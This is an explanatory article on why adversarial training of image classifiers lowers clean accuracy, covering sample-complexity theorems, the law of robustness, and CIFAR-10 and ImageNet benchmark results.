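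Better generalisation can recover some of the clean accuracy lost in robust training. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. On SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

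In another experiment, CIFAR-10 networks trained on the test images themselves reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This shows that a standard network can represent a robust labelling of those images. But it is poor evidence that the network could learn such a labelling from other images, since large networks can also memorise random labels.

### Robust accuracy can need more examples

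*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. The proof uses two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions with centres $\theta$ and $-\theta$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, where $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ and $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

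Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 5$, and every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$. A learner with a single labelled example $(x, y)$ can use $w = yx$ as its weights. On new inputs, $y\,(w\cdot x)$ has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,600, so clean accuracy is 99.99%.

But each weight is a true value of size 1 plus noise of size 5, so the weights' absolute values add up to about 40,700. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can lower $y\,(w\cdot x)$ by half of this sum, which is more than twice the mean of $y\,(w\cdot x)$, and robust accuracy is practically zero. Averaging $yx$ over ten examples removes much of the noise from the weights, so the sum falls to about 15,100 and robust accuracy rises to 99.5%.

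In general, the average needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. Schmidt and colleagues showed that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, any algorithm's expected robust error is close to one half.

This bound does not imply any loss of clean accuracy. With more examples, the average approaches $\theta$, which gives a classifier that is robust and has the best possible clean accuracy. The theorem could therefore explain why robust accuracy is low on a dataset of fixed size, but not why clean accuracy falls.

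The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every feature is $+1$ or $-1$. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate on clean data. A classifier that first rounds each feature to $+1$ or $-1$ needs no extra examples, because rounding removes any change smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, which helps explain why robustness reduces accuracy so little on MNIST.

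Robust accuracy requires more data than clean accuracy even when the classes are separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) considers classes that a linear classifier could separate robustly without any errors. If the size of the classes relative to the gap between them stays fixed, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number needed for clean accuracy does not depend on it.

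### How correct extra examples can raise clean error

Clean accuracy can fall even if every attacked training example has the right label and a perfect classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) for linear regression without noise, where the learner chooses the shortest weight vector that fits the training data.

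Suppose that the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training example is $(0, 0, 1)$, with target 1. The shortest weights that fit it are $(0, 0, 1)$. Now add the example $(1, 1, 0)$ with its correct target, which is also 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution divides this equally:

$$(0,\,0,\,1) \;\longrightarrow\; (0.5,\; 0.5,\; 1).$$

The extra example halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second, which had been correct. If the features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the expected squared error rises from $1$ to $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 10 = 2.75$. The learner spreads the correction over both weights because it minimises the length of the weight vector, which doesn't depend on how much each feature varies in the data.

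A further correct example at $(1, -1, 0)$ would determine all the weights and bring the error to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that extra examples never raise the error if the examples span every direction, or if the inputs vary equally in all directions. In their setting, the drop in accuracy comes from having too few examples and a bias toward the wrong kind of simplicity, and it disappears with enough data.

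The theorem requires the targets of the extra examples to match the true function. Small adversarial changes to a photograph plausibly meet this requirement. Strong noise may not, because it can hide the details that distinguish two classes while the training label stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the number of labelled images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite trend, with adversarial training improving clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and reducing it when there were many. The two trends may occur at different dataset sizes. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for a weak attacker, the gap can first grow and then shrink to zero as the training set grows.

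Unlabelled images can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels them, and a second network then trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never gives a higher clean error than ordinary training. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), self-training removed most of the trade-off in a simulated problem where the true function is a staircase.

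Tanner, Vilucchio and Loureiro (2025), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, studied which directions in the data are responsible for the loss of accuracy. They derived exact results for adversarially trained linear classifiers when the number of examples and the dimension grow in a fixed ratio. Some directions can be defended without losing accuracy, while others involve a trade-off that depends on how useful and how robust their features are. Protecting all directions uniformly is still an effective defence. These results are a reason not to blame isotropic smoothing for every loss of accuracy, though they don't cover deep networks trained with noise.

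### Smooth fits to noisy labels need many parameters

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with $p$ parameters that fit $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions. If a model's average squared training error is below the noise level of the labels, its steepest slope, called the Lipschitz constant, is at least of order

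$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a fit whose slope stays bounded needs about $nd$.

The proof begins with a single function whose slope is at most $L$ and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. It assumes isoperimetry, which means any function with a small slope takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The function can therefore be close to $+1$ on many inputs or close to $-1$ on many, but not both. For at least one of these two values, the probability that the function is close to it on a random input is at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that the function fits all $n$ labels is then about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection of $e^p$ functions, so one of them can be expected to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

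Bubeck and Sellke's bound applies only to models that fit label noise. With noiseless labels, a small model could be both smooth and perfectly accurate, and they note that the bound could also be avoided by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The bound concerns the model's steepest slope anywhere, measured for $\ell_2$ changes to the input. It does not measure robust accuracy on test images or how much clean accuracy a smaller robust network would lose.

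A smooth fit to the training data also does not guarantee good predictions. Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth fit with about $nd$ parameters by placing a smooth bump of the right height at each training input. For inputs spread over a high-dimensional sphere, nearly every new input would fall outside all the bumps and receive the value zero.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" compares its law with experiments on MNIST and ImageNet but calls the comparison highly speculative. For MNIST, it assumes an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. With 60,000 images, the law then requires roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million.

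"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that robust networks for ImageNet need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension of the data. The paper also cites a measurement of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million images, that dimension would require only about 560 million parameters, which existing networks already had.

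One result in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry condition. According to Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, the bound then falls to order $\sqrt{n/p}$, which removes the extra factor of $d$ in the number of parameters. Peter proved that the original rate still holds for a wider class of inputs, as long as the model is not too complex relative to the number of examples. He also cites a result by Bombari and colleagues (2023) that one type of model, random features, remains non-robust however many parameters it has. A large model may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit to noisy labels.

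### What adversarially trained networks achieve

The gap in clean accuracy has narrowed in practice as researchers have added data. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The figures from Raghunathan and colleagues all come from the same Wide ResNet design, attacked with 20 steps. The last column gives the accuracy of the same design after ordinary training, which included the extra images if the robust network used them.

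| Source and training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial | No | 79.6% | 41.9% | 92.2% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% | 95.2% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% | 95.2% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 91.8% | 58.5% | 96.4% |
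| Raghunathan and colleagues, TRADES self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 63.1% | 96.4% |

With plain adversarial training, the extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 to 4.6 points and raised robust accuracy by nearly 13 points. With TRADES, they reduced the loss from 11.2 to 6.7 points and raised robust accuracy by nearly 8. The part of the loss that disappeared was avoidable, since more data of the same kind removed it.

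Small networks still lose much more accuracy. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, trained networks on attacked images and had them imitate larger networks. Their ResNet-18 reached 84.0% clean accuracy and 51.9% under AutoAttack, about 11 points below the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18. In an existing version of the method, increasing the network from 1 million to 21 million parameters raised both clean accuracy, from 78.9% to 83.9%, and robust accuracy, from 44.3% to 53.5%.

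Results on ImageNet have improved too. At a budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained Swin transformer from 2024 beat the adversarially trained network in Qin and colleagues' 2019 comparison by 8 points in clean accuracy and 16 in robust accuracy. The network designs, training and attacks all differ, so the improvement has no single cause.

How much clean accuracy a classifier loses also depends on what the attacker may change. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand small rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9%.

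On CIFAR-10, the self-trained network reaches 58.5% robust accuracy against pixel changes of 8/255. If that figure holds up against stronger attacks, a classifier can be this robust and lose at most 4.6 points of test accuracy compared with an ordinary network of the same design. Higher robust accuracy might require a larger loss, and none of the theorems above gives the size of the unavoidable loss for real photographs.
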